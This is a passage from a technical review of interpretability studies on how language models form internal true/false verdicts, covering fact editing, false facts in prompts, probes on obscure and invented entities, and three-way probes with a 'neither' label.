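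Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress old facts instead of overwriting them. They think the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, which later layers attend to too much. In GPT-2 XL, the original answer had an average probability of 0.045 before editing, and the new answer had a probability of 0.87 after editing with ROME. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The suppression therefore seems necessary for most of these edits, though they analysed attention only in the two smaller models.

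### Following one edit to a verdict

One of their examples changes the object of "Marie Curie discovered" from "radium" to "krypton". The studies of ROME and MEMIT described above measured completions, so the claims below about verdicts are inferences.

Completion is the simple part. The edit changes what the MLP layer adds at "Curie", and the model continues with "krypton".

To obtain an internal verdict, researchers would give the model two complete claims, one with "krypton" and one with "radium", and apply a truth probe at the full stop. Both claims begin with the same words as the completion prompt, so both contain the edited signal. The hypotheses predict different probe scores.

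| What the score depends on | Krypton claim | Radium claim |
|---|---|---|
| The edited link alone | Rises | Falls |
| The edited link and an unchanged link from radium to Curie | Rises partway | Falls partway |
| A separate store of verdicts | Stays low | Stays high |
| How strongly the model recalls something about Curie | Rises | Rises or stays high |

If the krypton claim's score rose, the model might have detected that the claim matches what it recalls, or the probe might have responded to the unusually strong signal that the edit creates. Testing the radium claim as well separates these explanations, because its score should fall only if the model compares the claim with what it recalls.

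The stated verdict could still follow the old fact, even if the model's completion and internal verdict follow the edit. To ask whether Curie discovered radium, researchers have to name radium, and Xie and colleagues found that naming the old answer can bring it back. It returns in the later layers at the end of the prompt, where earlier patching and steering experiments found that a stated verdict forms. The model could therefore represent a mismatch for radium in its middle layers and still answer that the claim is true.

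### When the false fact is only in the prompt

A false statement in the prompt gives the model an attribute that conflicts with the stored one, without changing the model's weights. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in a marked section of the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B acted on the false fact without citing the prompt only 9% of the time. Words meaning "false" appeared much more strongly in its middle layers than when the prompt contained no such fact. This suggests the model still used its stored knowledge to mark the statement as false.

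They then trained the model on documents about many different false facts, stating each document's fact in the prompt before it. With 10,000 training facts, the model acted on new false facts 86% of the time without citing the prompt. In a similarly trained version, the signs of falsity also fell to about the level seen for true facts. Training had not stored the new facts in the weights, so the model must have learned to use facts from the prompt in place of those it had stored. A comparison could work this way if attention retrieved the attribute from the prompt instead of from the subject's enriched vector.

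But the lens counts certain words, and a model might process a statement as false without those words appearing. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for not citing the prompt, which they warn makes their measure of belief less trustworthy.

Slocum and colleagues got a different result with ordinary prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. They had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the one that worked best. With these prompts, their standard truth probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false for most facts. In their introduction, they describe prompted facts as internally distinct from genuine knowledge, which fits the results from their stricter probe but not from the standard one.

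The difference could come from the more persuasive prompts, the larger model or the way each study measured the verdict. A probe on multiple-choice answers may detect which answer is correct according to the prompt, while the lens may detect disagreement with stored knowledge. When Slocum and colleagues told the model to scrutinise its beliefs, the probe's truth scores fell more for prompted facts than for facts from document training. A changed probe score therefore doesn't prove that a stored fact has changed. Researchers also need to check that the new attribute persists when the prompt doesn't mention it.

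### When the verdict does not change

Suppose an edit reliably makes the model produce "krypton", but a probe still rates the radium claim as true and the krypton claim as false. We would expect this if the model stored verdicts separately, but the model might instead have another copy of the fact. That copy could be in the link from radium to Curie, in other MLP layers, or in attention heads like those Geva and colleagues found linking names directly to answers. A comparison that used one of these copies would still favour radium.

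The edit might also change only how the model extracts the answer. ROME chooses its new value by how well the model predicts the word after "discovered". Attention heads at "discovered" may respond to the edit while heads at the full stop still retrieve the original attribute. In that case the verdict would depend on recall, but the edit would have changed recall at "discovered" rather than at the full stop, where the verdict needs it.

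Researchers could separate these explanations by also editing the link from radium to Curie, then checking which attribute the attention heads at the full stop retrieve. If the verdict changed after this second edit, the first edit had missed a copy of the fact. If the full stop still received "radium" from Curie's vector, the edit had not reached the information that the verdict might use. A separate store would become likely only if the model still gave the old verdict after every known route had stopped supplying the old answer.

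Researchers would also need a control edit, because an unusually strong signal at "Curie" could disturb the verdict whatever fact it concerned. Changing Curie's country of birth with the same method should leave the judgment about radium intact. If it lowered the score as much as the krypton edit did, the drop would not show that the verdict depended on the stored discovery.

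## Verdicts about well-known and obscure entities

Obscure entities are a natural counterpart to editing, because a model has weaker links, or none, for a town that its training text rarely mentioned. The comparison hypothesis and the hypothesis that verdicts are stored separately both predict a weaker truth signal for such a town, so only how the signal weakens could help decide between them.

### Measuring familiarity

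Most developers don't publish their training text, so researchers usually can't count how often an entity appears in it. Some use Wikipedia page views as a substitute. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* found that 5% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were correct for the least viewed subjects and 52% for the most viewed. But page views measure readers' interest, which can rise after a model's training ends.

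Another substitute is the number of facts about an entity in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. This number partly reflects which topics the graph's editors chose to cover. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared one such count with mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. ESPN and Dell Technologies were each the object of at least 15 facts in the graph but appeared only once in the articles.

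*KGHaluBench* (2026) measures how well known an entity is by combining six counts, including page views, recorded statements and article length, and adjusting for the type of entity. The adjustment is based on how well models answered questions about each type, so using this measure to predict a model's accuracy would be partly circular. Filters can also remove the most obscure entities before measurement starts. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) randomly sampled 10,000 Wikipedia articles, but only from those with at least 2,000 characters and ten recorded statements.

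All these measures describe the entity, but a verdict depends on a particular fact about it. A model may be trained on many thousands of mentions of hydrogen without learning its melting point. The know-rate avoids this problem because it tests the facts themselves, but it misses facts that a model has stored but doesn't produce. Vicidomini also warns against comparing know-rates across model families, since their tokenizers and completion styles differ.

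Familiarity may have a threshold effect. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tested whether a simple linear map could recover the object of a fact from the model's hidden state for the subject. Such maps appeared only when the subjects and objects were frequent enough in the training text, and the threshold differed between models. The study concerns recall rather than true-or-false judgment, but a verdict that relied on these representations might fail abruptly below some frequency.

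### Common facts and CounterFact

Vicidomini compared two sets of claims using Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first had 45 pairs about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and currencies, all of which the model could complete. The second had 250 pairs from CounterFact, which includes obscure facts such as the mother tongue of a minor historical figure. The model's know-rate on CounterFact was 32%.

He read the hidden states after layer 16 of 28 in two ways. One used a single axis, the main direction along which the two members of each pair differ. The other used a full probe, a logistic regression trained on all the numbers in the hidden state. The table gives each method's AUC on pairs not used for fitting.

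| Claims | Pairs | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini concludes from the first two rows that the truth signal becomes weaker and more spread out when a model doesn't know the facts. The signal is clearly weaker on CounterFact, but the two sets also differ in their relations and wording. Subject matter alone can also have a large effect. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier experiment that trains a probe on five topics and tests it on a sixth. In the middle layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe was 92% accurate on cities and 70% accurate on chemical elements, even though chemical elements are well known.

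Classifiers sometimes do well on CounterFact too. In *DePass* (2025), classifiers trained on CounterFact and TruthfulQA in other Llama and Qwen models often exceeded 90% accuracy in the middle and late layers. The models, the number of training examples or the choice of final token may explain part of the difference.

Garg shows that a change in the data can look like a change in the model. He trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, then tested them on a different kind of data. A probe's R² (the share of variation it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the best R² obtainable from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so relative to that limit the probe did about as well as before.

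### Is the signal more spread out?

The claim about dimensionality rests on the gap between the single axis and the full probe, which grew by only 0.011 from common facts to CounterFact. With only 45 pairs in the common-facts set, a difference this small could be chance. The claim also depends on how the scores are compared. On common facts, the axis ordered 6.2% of true–false comparisons wrongly and the full probe 1.1%, so the axis made more than five times as many errors. On CounterFact, it made only 1.4 times as many. By that ratio, the single axis is a worse substitute for the full probe on common facts than on CounterFact.

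A more basic problem is that a logistic probe also uses a single direction, which it learns from the labels. The gap is therefore between two single directions, and it can appear even when truth occupies only one dimension.

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, (t + n, n), where t is the claim's truth and n reflects its topic. The two claims in a pair share a topic, so subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels n and gives an axis along the first entry. A single claim's score on that axis is t + n, so its topic adds noise. A trained probe can subtract the second entry from the first and recover t exactly. The probe then does better than the axis because topic information interferes with the axis, not because truth is spread over several directions.

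When Vicidomini added a second direction, the next most important one, the AUC on CounterFact rose only from 0.792 to 0.795. He suggests instead that the signal for an unknown fact is scattered over many directions that also carry other features. That may be right, but a weaker signal along one direction, with the same amount of noise, would also make true and false claims overlap.

### The same claims in different models

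Vicidomini used the same CounterFact pairs for all 14 models, so the relations and wording stay fixed while the know-rate varies. This is a better test than the comparison with common facts. The table shows the model families with more than one model.

| Model | Know-rate | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
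| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32% | 0.790 | 0.848 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 40% | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Granite 1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite 3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |

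He reports that within each model family, the gap falls as the know-rate rises. The two Llama models fit this, but the gap rises with the know-rate in the Granite and Gemma pairs and between the two smallest Qwen models. The Gemma models completed 71 and 69 of 200 facts, yet their gaps differ by 0.091, so instruction tuning seems to matter much more than knowledge in that pair.

The strength of the signal follows the know-rate more closely. The full probe's AUC rises with the know-rate in the Llama and Granite families and, apart from a negligible difference between two models at 32%, in the Qwen family. This could be an effect of size, since larger models usually have higher know-rates and also do better at most other things, but one comparison suggests otherwise. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B has about twice as many parameters as Qwen2.5-1.5B but almost the same know-rate and AUC, while the general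 3B model has a higher know-rate and a higher AUC. This is only one comparison, and extra training on code may have affected more than the model's store of facts.

The know-rate is a poor predictor of the full probe's score across model families. OLMo-2-1B completed 33% of the facts and its full probe scored 0.644, while TinyLlama completed 31% and its full probe scored 0.831.

### How far the know-rate can explain the score

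We can also ask how high an AUC could be if a probe worked only on facts the model can complete. Let k be the know-rate, and assume that true and false claims about all other facts look the same to the probe. A random true claim and a random false claim both concern unknown facts with probability (1 − k)², and the probe orders half of these wrongly. At best it gets every other comparison right, so

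AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − k)² / 2

For a know-rate of 32%, the limit is 0.77, but the full probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.854. If the know-rate on the 200 tested prompts is close to that of the 250 pairs, the hidden states must separate at least some true and false claims about facts that the model failed to complete.

This agrees with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models can judge facts before they can produce them. But the know-rate may have missed some stored facts, or the model may have guessed well from the names.

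### A truth set sampled by fame

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built a much larger set of claims that reduces several of these problems. They drew facts from Wikidata5M, a knowledge graph, and wrote one sentence template for each of 37 relations. Each subject appears in one true and one false claim. The false claim replaces the correct object with one that is correct for another subject in the same relation, so "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" becomes "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps".

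Wu and Wei ranked subjects by fame and sampled from each tenth of the ranking, because a random sample of known entities could consist mostly of names that appeared often in the models' training data. They included at most 30,000 subjects per relation, and the finished set has about 1.15 million claims. No relation appears in both the training and the test claims, so a probe can't succeed by learning which objects are usually right for a given relation.

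They tested 20 base models from five families. Their main probe reads every layer and every token, and they report its error, E = 1 − AUC. With a million training labels, the error in the Qwen2.5 models fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, close to the curve

E(N) = 0.15 N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size multiplied the error by about 0.86. In the other families, the factor ranged from 0.76 for Qwen3.5 to 0.93 for Ministral-3.

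These errors are pooled across subjects of every level of fame, so they can't show whether a larger model improves mainly on obscure subjects. If a model separated each fact either perfectly or not at all, then by the limit above the smallest Qwen model would have to separate at least 40% of the facts and the largest at least 67%. But a weak signal on nearly every fact could produce the same errors.

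The error also fell with model size on Wu and Wei's five other tasks, including judging whether a request is harmful. The improvement may therefore come from larger models representing many distinctions more clearly, rather than from recall.

A probe's score also depends on how many labels it is trained on. A probe on the 0.5B model needed an estimated 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best score, while a probe on the 72B model needed an estimated 240. A probe trained on a few hundred claims may therefore score poorly because it had too little training, not because the signal is missing. This could affect obscure facts in particular, if their signal is weaker.

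### Correct verdicts without the fact

A model can reach the right verdict on an obscure person without having stored anything about them. The person's name may suggest a nationality, and so a language or a birthplace. The object of a claim can also help, either because it is correct so often that accepting it is usually right, or because it doesn't fit the subject at all. Servedio and colleagues criticise an earlier dataset for false claims such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a model can reject without knowing how zebras move.

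Suppose the true claim is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army. The table shows three possible false objects, and only the last comes from Wu and Wei.

| False object | How a model could reject it without the fact |
|---|---|
| Hindi | Nobody serves in a language. |
| French Navy | The name sounds English. |
| United States Marine Corps | The Army is larger, so more people served in it. |

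Taking the false object from the same relation rules out the first shortcut, but it rules out the second only when the two objects are equally plausible for the name. Another of Wu and Wei's pairs gives the original language of *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar* as either Hindi or Korean, and the title alone makes Hindi the better guess.

The third shortcut can still work too. Suppose eight of ten people served in the Army and two in the Marines. Each false object has to differ from the true one, so eight people get a false claim about the Marines and two get one about the Army. A model that accepts every claim about the Army and rejects every claim about the Marines is right on 16 of the 20 claims, without using anyone's name.

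To remove this advantage, we can use each object equally often in true and false claims. Of these ten people, we can then keep only the two Marines and two of the soldiers. The same rule is now right on four of eight claims, which is chance. But we have to discard most of the data. Wu and Wei dropped one relation because they could assign false objects to only 758 of its 1,657 subjects, a shortage that a very common object would cause.

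They also excluded facts whose subject and object share a word, since the matching spelling would reveal the answer. A classifier that saw only the text of a single claim could still partly tell true claims from false ones, with an AUC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on subclasses. For example, the claims about Genichi Kawakami give his given name as either "Gen'ichi" or "Angelo", and the spelling makes the right one easy to pick.

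Garg proposes judging a probe by how much it adds to such a text-only score, which he calls the floor:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score possible with the full input. On given names, with a floor of 0.85 and a ceiling of 1, a probe with an AUC of 0.90 would recover (0.90 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or a third of the available range. If the floor were 0.5, the same AUC would recover 80%.

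Shortcuts probably make a model's verdicts about obscure entities look better than its knowledge warrants. The model may have only a clue to the answer when a person is obscure. The clue adds little for a famous person because the model may also have stored the fact. Accuracy would then fall less steeply than the number of stored facts as entities become more obscure.

A model that relies on a clue could still make a comparison. The pieces of an unfamiliar name might lead it to guess "India", and it could compare that guess with the stated country. A correct verdict would then be evidence that the model made the comparison, but not that it had stored a fact about the person.

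### Stated verdicts on knowledge-graph claims

Clues of this kind complicate the largest test of stated verdicts, *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used DBpedia, which holds about 17 million facts from Wikipedia. They asked older LLaMA-2 and Gemma models whether claims were true or false, and told them to answer "I don't know" if they couldn't tell. Each model judged 2,000 true and 2,000 false claims three times, and the researchers counted its most common answer to each claim.

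| Model | "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 14% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 88% |
| Gemma-2B | 11% |
| Gemma-7B | 19% |

The option to give no verdict seems to measure a model's willingness to commit to an answer at least as much as its knowledge. The largest model chose it for 88% of the claims, while a smaller model from the same family gave a verdict on 97%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the largest model may have a clearer sense of what it doesn't know, but it is hard to believe that it lacked an answer to so many claims.

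To cover the whole graph, they trained a classifier to predict a model's answers from hidden states. It predicted the 13B model's answers almost as well from the 7B model's hidden states (an F1 score of 0.930) as from the 13B model's own (0.932). The classifier may therefore rely largely on features of the claim that both models represent, such as its topic or relation, rather than on what a particular model has stored.

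The estimated performance did not correlate strongly with page views or with the number of an entity's links in the graph. This is weak evidence that familiarity doesn't matter, because the researchers averaged the popularity of subject and object, so a claim about an obscure person born in London would count as fairly popular. They also made false claims by replacing an entity or relation at random, which often produces nonsense that a model can reject whoever the subject is. And the estimated share of correct verdicts was 96% for LLaMA-2-13B and under 1% for LLaMA-2-70B, which leaves little variation for popularity to explain.

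### Comparing known and unknown facts within one dataset

Some studies sort facts by whether a model has stored them, but mainly to discard those it hasn't. Servedio and colleagues rank every candidate object for a fact by perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a sentence a high probability. They drop the fact unless the true sentence's perplexity is among the lowest, and they favour false sentences that also have low perplexity, which makes the remaining falsehoods more plausible by that model's estimates.

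*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) filters facts by the model's verdicts. It pairs each of about 1,200 true facts with a false claim that uses another object from the same relation, and keeps a pair only if the model favours "true" for the first and "false" for the second. A model that answered at random would pass a quarter of the pairs, and one that always answered "true" would pass none, even if it had stored every fact. Sorting facts by whether the model can complete them is better for studying how verdicts depend on knowledge, because it doesn't select facts by the verdicts being studied.

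Researchers could apply this to Wu and Wei's claims, dividing those in each relation by the subject's fame and by whether the model completes the fact. They would then need to look at more than the AUC. Suppose a probe gives the true and false claims about a famous subject scores of 8 and 5, and those about an obscure subject scores of 4 and 1. It scores the true claim 3 points higher in both pairs, but the true claim about the obscure subject scores below the false claim about the famous one, so the AUC over all four claims is only 0.75.

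In that example, the signal shifts with familiarity but does not weaken. We would expect this if the probe partly measured how strongly the model recalls something about the subject. The toy model of comparison instead predicts that the scores of true and false claims move closer together as the stored link weakens. The average scores of true and false claims at each level of fame would show which of these happens.

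## Verdicts about fictional and invented entities

A claim about an obscure village is true or false even if a model has stored nothing about the village. A model has probably stored a good deal about Bikini Bottom from the cartoon, though the town does not exist. Norminsk, an invented place, does not exist either, and a model has stored nothing about it. Comparing these cases can help show whether a probe responds to truth or to recall, but researchers first have to decide which verdict is correct for claims about places that don't exist.

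### Choosing the label

"Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" could count as false because the Pacific contains no such town, as neither true nor false because the name refers to nothing, or as true because the town is in the Pacific in the cartoon. *About the Unreal* (2025) supports the last reading with the example "Superman is strong", which people understand as a claim about the story and have to evaluate relative to it.

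The choice also affects the negated claim, "Bikini Bottom is not located in the Pacific Ocean." The negation is arguably true if the original is false because the town doesn't exist, false if the original is true in the story, and neither true nor false if the original is neither.

Dies and colleagues label all fictional claims "neither", even those that are true in the story, because they want the labels to track real-world truth, which they consider especially important in medicine. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) instead labels "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. Probes trained on these two sets of labels could give different verdicts on the same hidden state, and each verdict would be correct under the labels used to train that probe.

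Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define the labels by what the model has stored, which they call K. A claim φ is

- true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither if both probabilities fall below their thresholds.

By this definition, the Bikini Bottom claim may well be true, since a model's training text probably supports it. The label "neither" therefore means a lack of stored support in one study and a lack of real-world truth in the other. The two definitions agree on invented entities but can conflict on fictional ones.

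The prompts differ in a similar way. In their first version, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let models answer "I do not have sufficient knowledge" or "The statement is too ambiguous", and counted both as neither. Dies and colleagues offered "The statement is neither true nor false". For a statement about Norminsk, a model could reasonably choose "I do not have sufficient knowledge" but reject "neither true nor false", since a town it has never encountered might still exist.

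### Making names that a model has not met

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generate names by recombining runs of letters from real ones. The probability of moving from run a to run b depends on how often b follows a in the real names:

T(b | a) = count(a → b) / Σₓ count(a → x)

If "la" is followed by another run of letters ten times in a list of country names, and that run is "nd" four times, the generator continues "la" with "nd" 40% of the time. The researchers used runs of two letters for countries and three for everything else. They checked the generated names against databases and web searches and removed any that existed. They then paired the remaining names in sentences such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia".

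Dies and colleagues took their fictional claims from lists of imaginary towns, drugs and diseases, and from the vocabularies of Roald Dahl and two constructed languages, Dothraki and Na'vi. The label "neither" is debatable for the constructed languages, because people can look up what a Na'vi word means. Dies and colleagues also added a second set of claims based on the spelling of fictional names, such as "The city of Eustapor is located in Oklanian". If only the spelling mattered, this set should affect a model in the same way as the fictional claims.

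To check that the invented names were less familiar, they averaged the probabilities each model gave to the object's tokens. The table shows the averages for Llama 3 8B.

| Claims | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.229 | 0.365 | 0.104 |
| False | 0.220 | 0.355 | 0.101 |
| Fictional | 0.160 | 0.060 | 0.031 |
| Fictional, true in the story | 0.160 | 0.100 | 0.031 |
| Invented, either set | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.004 |

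The invented objects are clearly harder to predict, but true and false claims score almost the same. If the measure reflected stored facts, true claims should score much higher, because a model that has stored Surat's country should give India a much higher probability than Peru. The measure seems to reflect mainly how predictable the names are. For example, once "Dominican" has appeared, "Republic" is easy to predict whether or not the claim is true. Many fictional towns are also set in real places, such as Quahog in Rhode Island, which would raise their scores.

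Parts of the invented names could also lead a model to recall stored information. Norminsk sounds like a Russian city, and "candigemia" closely resembles candidemia, a real fungal infection of the blood. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that researchers still need to check whether invented names are a good substitute for facts that a model doesn't know.

### A probe with three answers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that can classify a claim as true, false or neither. They treat each claim as a bag of token vectors with a single label. They train one classifier to pick out true claims, another for false claims and another for neither. Training each classifier takes three steps:

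1. Fit a linear classifier to whole bags and use it to score every token in the claims with the target label.
2. Keep the tokens with the highest scores as positive examples, provided they come from the object onwards, and treat all other tokens as negative examples.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to the individual tokens.

They then rescale the three classifiers' scores to z₁, z₂ and z₃ and convert them into probabilities:

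pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 2 for true, 0 for false and 1 for neither give probabilities of 67%, 9% and 24%. A final step uses held-out claims to determine which labels can't be ruled out. In the first version, the remaining labels should include the correct one at least 90% of the time. The probe abstains unless exactly one label remains.

The tests covered 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Results were generally best on cities and worse on medicine and word definitions. Direct questioning worked better with chat models than with base models, and Gemma 7B on medicine and Llama 3.2 3B on word definitions did little better than chance. The probes' results depended much less on whether a model had chat training.

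The methods differ most clearly on invented claims. The table shows the share of word-definition claims that each method classified correctly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Method | True | False | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 55% | 89% | 62% |
| Difference-of-means probe | 81% | 85% | 7% |
| Three-way probe | 86% | 86% | 98% |

The difference-of-means probe could answer "neither" only when a score was unusual for both true and false claims. It classified 62% of the claims about invented entities as false and 31% as true. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy network would classify them all as true, which doesn't match these results. But a real model may associate something with the invented names, and the threshold of such a probe is unreliable.

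The comparison is somewhat unfair to the difference-of-means probe, which was trained without invented claims. A standard three-class classifier trained only on the last token is a better comparison. Averaged over all models and domains, it did about as well as the three-way probe when both used the last token. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on the third label. Searching the whole claim mainly helped the probe transfer to other domains and ignore irrelevant tokens.

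### Does the third label change the geometry?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models do not represent true and false as opposites. If they did, the directions for "is true" and "is false" should point opposite ways along a single axis, giving an effective rank of 1. The effective rank was 1.93, close to the maximum of 2 for two directions.

The training method alone could produce this result, because each classifier has to separate its label from both of the others. Suppose that true claims lie at (1, 0), false claims at (−1, 0) and invented claims at (0, 3). True and false are exact opposites on the first axis. But if we subtract the average of the other two groups from each group, we get

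is-true: (1, 0) − (−0.5, 1.5) = (1.5, −1.5)

is-false: (−1, 0) − (0.5, 1.5) = (−1.5, −1.5)

These directions are at right angles and have an effective rank of 2. Both point away from the invented claims, which makes them look less opposed than they are. The actual classifiers are support vector machines rather than differences of means, but the invented claims would probably affect them similarly. It would be fairer to train the true and false directions without the invented claims.

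The third signal could also be present without affecting what the model does. In the current version of their paper, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steer the models along the is-true direction and find that this changes the probability of correct objects more than that of random words. They don't report the same test for the is-neither direction.

### Disturbing verdicts about real claims

Dies and colleagues measured whether treating fictional and invented claims as true changes a model's verdicts on real ones, such as "Surat is located in India". Their results don't show how a model judges claims about a fictional place such as Bikini Bottom. They tested 21 models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters, and each test covered cities, medicine and word definitions.

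In the behavioural test, the prompt begins with 100 fictional or invented claims, presented as assumptions. The model then judges whether a real claim is true, false or neither. The retraction rate is the share of true claims accepted without these assumptions that the model no longer accepts with them. If a model accepts 80 true claims without the assumptions and only 39 of those with them, its retraction rate is 41/80, or 0.51. The table shows the medians across models.

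| Claims in the prompt | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, based on real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, based on fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Invented claims disturbed the verdicts more than fictional ones did, and the pattern was similar when prompts contained 20 or 50 claims. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. The spelling of the names probably doesn't explain it, because the names based on fiction were at least as disruptive as those based on real names.

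But the retraction rate counts both "false" and "neither" as retractions. After 100 meaningless claims, a model may start to answer "neither" to everything without changing its judgment of where Surat is. Reporting the two answers separately would help rule this out.

The retractions also seem to concentrate on certain kinds of claims. Dies and colleagues grouped the retracted claims by their hidden states and had Claude Sonnet 4 suggest a theme for each group. Rare or obscure concepts were a theme in 15 of the 21 models, and ambiguous names, such as Lima in Ohio, were a theme in 10. This fits the idea that weakly stored facts are easier to disturb, but Dies and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

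### Why the probe results look so stable

In the other test, Dies and colleagues changed the labels instead of the prompt. They retrained the three-way probe with fictional or invented claims labelled as true, then checked whether it still accepted held-out true claims. The median retraction rates stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicine and 0.08 for words. As a control, they gave the label "true" to random vectors with similar statistics to real hidden states. Their counts for all 21 models together give these retraction rates:

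| Relabelled as true | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, based on real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Invented, based on fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Fictional, true in the story | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Random vectors | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

For cities, fictional claims caused more retractions than invented ones, the opposite of the behavioural result. In medicine, invented claims caused no more retractions than random vectors. These figures give little support to the claim that unfamiliarity makes the internal verdict less stable.

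Relabelling changes the probe but not the model, so the hidden states for the Surat claim are identical in every condition. We therefore can't conclude from 0.51 and 0.02 that the prompt changes a model's answers but leaves its internal verdict intact. A low retraction rate may mean that a linear classifier can accept the relabelled claims without losing many true ones, or that the probe failed to learn the new labels, since the rate counts only real true claims.

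The result also depends on the type of probe. With random vectors labelled as true, the retraction rate of a difference-of-means probe ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Dies and colleagues attribute this variation to the probe's reliance on group averages rather than to instability in the models.

To compare the internal and stated verdicts, researchers would have to keep the probe fixed and apply it to the Surat claim after the 100 invented ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used this approach with personas. Prompts and examples made models answer like historical figures, but the scores from a probe trained on the original model changed little. Invented claims might have the same effect, although unlike a persona, they don't specify whose views the model should express.

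### Stability as a matter of degree

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure how well a verdict survives alongside the model's other verdicts. They use the three-way probe to sort claims into those the model believes, those it disbelieves and those on which it suspends belief, which is how they interpret "neither". The stability of a believed claim P is

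γ(P) = share of other claims x, believed or suspended, for which P(P | x) > t

The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the claims the model believes. Another three-way probe, applied to the sentence "Given x, P", estimates the probability of P given x. If this probability stays above t for 88 of 100 other claims x, the stability of P is 0.88.

Across 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the typical average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicine and 0.74 for word definitions. A claim's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. When the researchers repeatedly challenged the models in conversation about claims with similar probabilities, the models' judgments of the less stable claims shifted more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain.

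This measure helps show how easily a verdict changes, but it relies on the untested assumption that "neither" means suspended belief. The training labels count "Given x, P" as true whenever P is true and x is not false, so a perfect probe would give almost every true claim a stability close to 1. Low stability could therefore reflect the probe's difficulty with certain sentences. The researchers note that the same claims tend to be unstable across models, and that shared measurement problems could explain part of this agreement.

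### What the neither signal might represent

A probe that separates invented claims from real ones could be detecting that the invented claims have no truth value, that they contain unfamiliar names, or that the model has recalled nothing relevant. All three explanations predict the same result for claims about Norminsk, but they predict different results for some other claims. The table shows which claims should produce a strong "neither" signal under each explanation.

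| Claim | No truth value | Unfamiliar names | Nothing recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norminsk is located in Jamoates. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean. | Yes | No | No |
| An obscure village is located in India. | No | Yes | Yes |
| A famous person has a blood type that nobody has published. | No | No | Yes |

For invented names, a missing truth value seems the least likely explanation. A model has no record of Norminsk, but it may have no record of many real villages either. Nothing it has stored would indicate that Norminsk doesn't exist, so it would have to guess from the unfamiliar name or the lack of recalled facts.

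Unfamiliar names are harder to rule out as an explanation. The generated names reproduce the letter patterns of real ones, but a tokenizer may still split them into unusual combinations of tokens. The probe's transfer between domains doesn't rule this out, because the researchers generated the invented cities, drugs and words in the same way. In these datasets, both names in an invented claim are made up, so a probe could identify the claim as invented from the object alone.

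### True and false within a story

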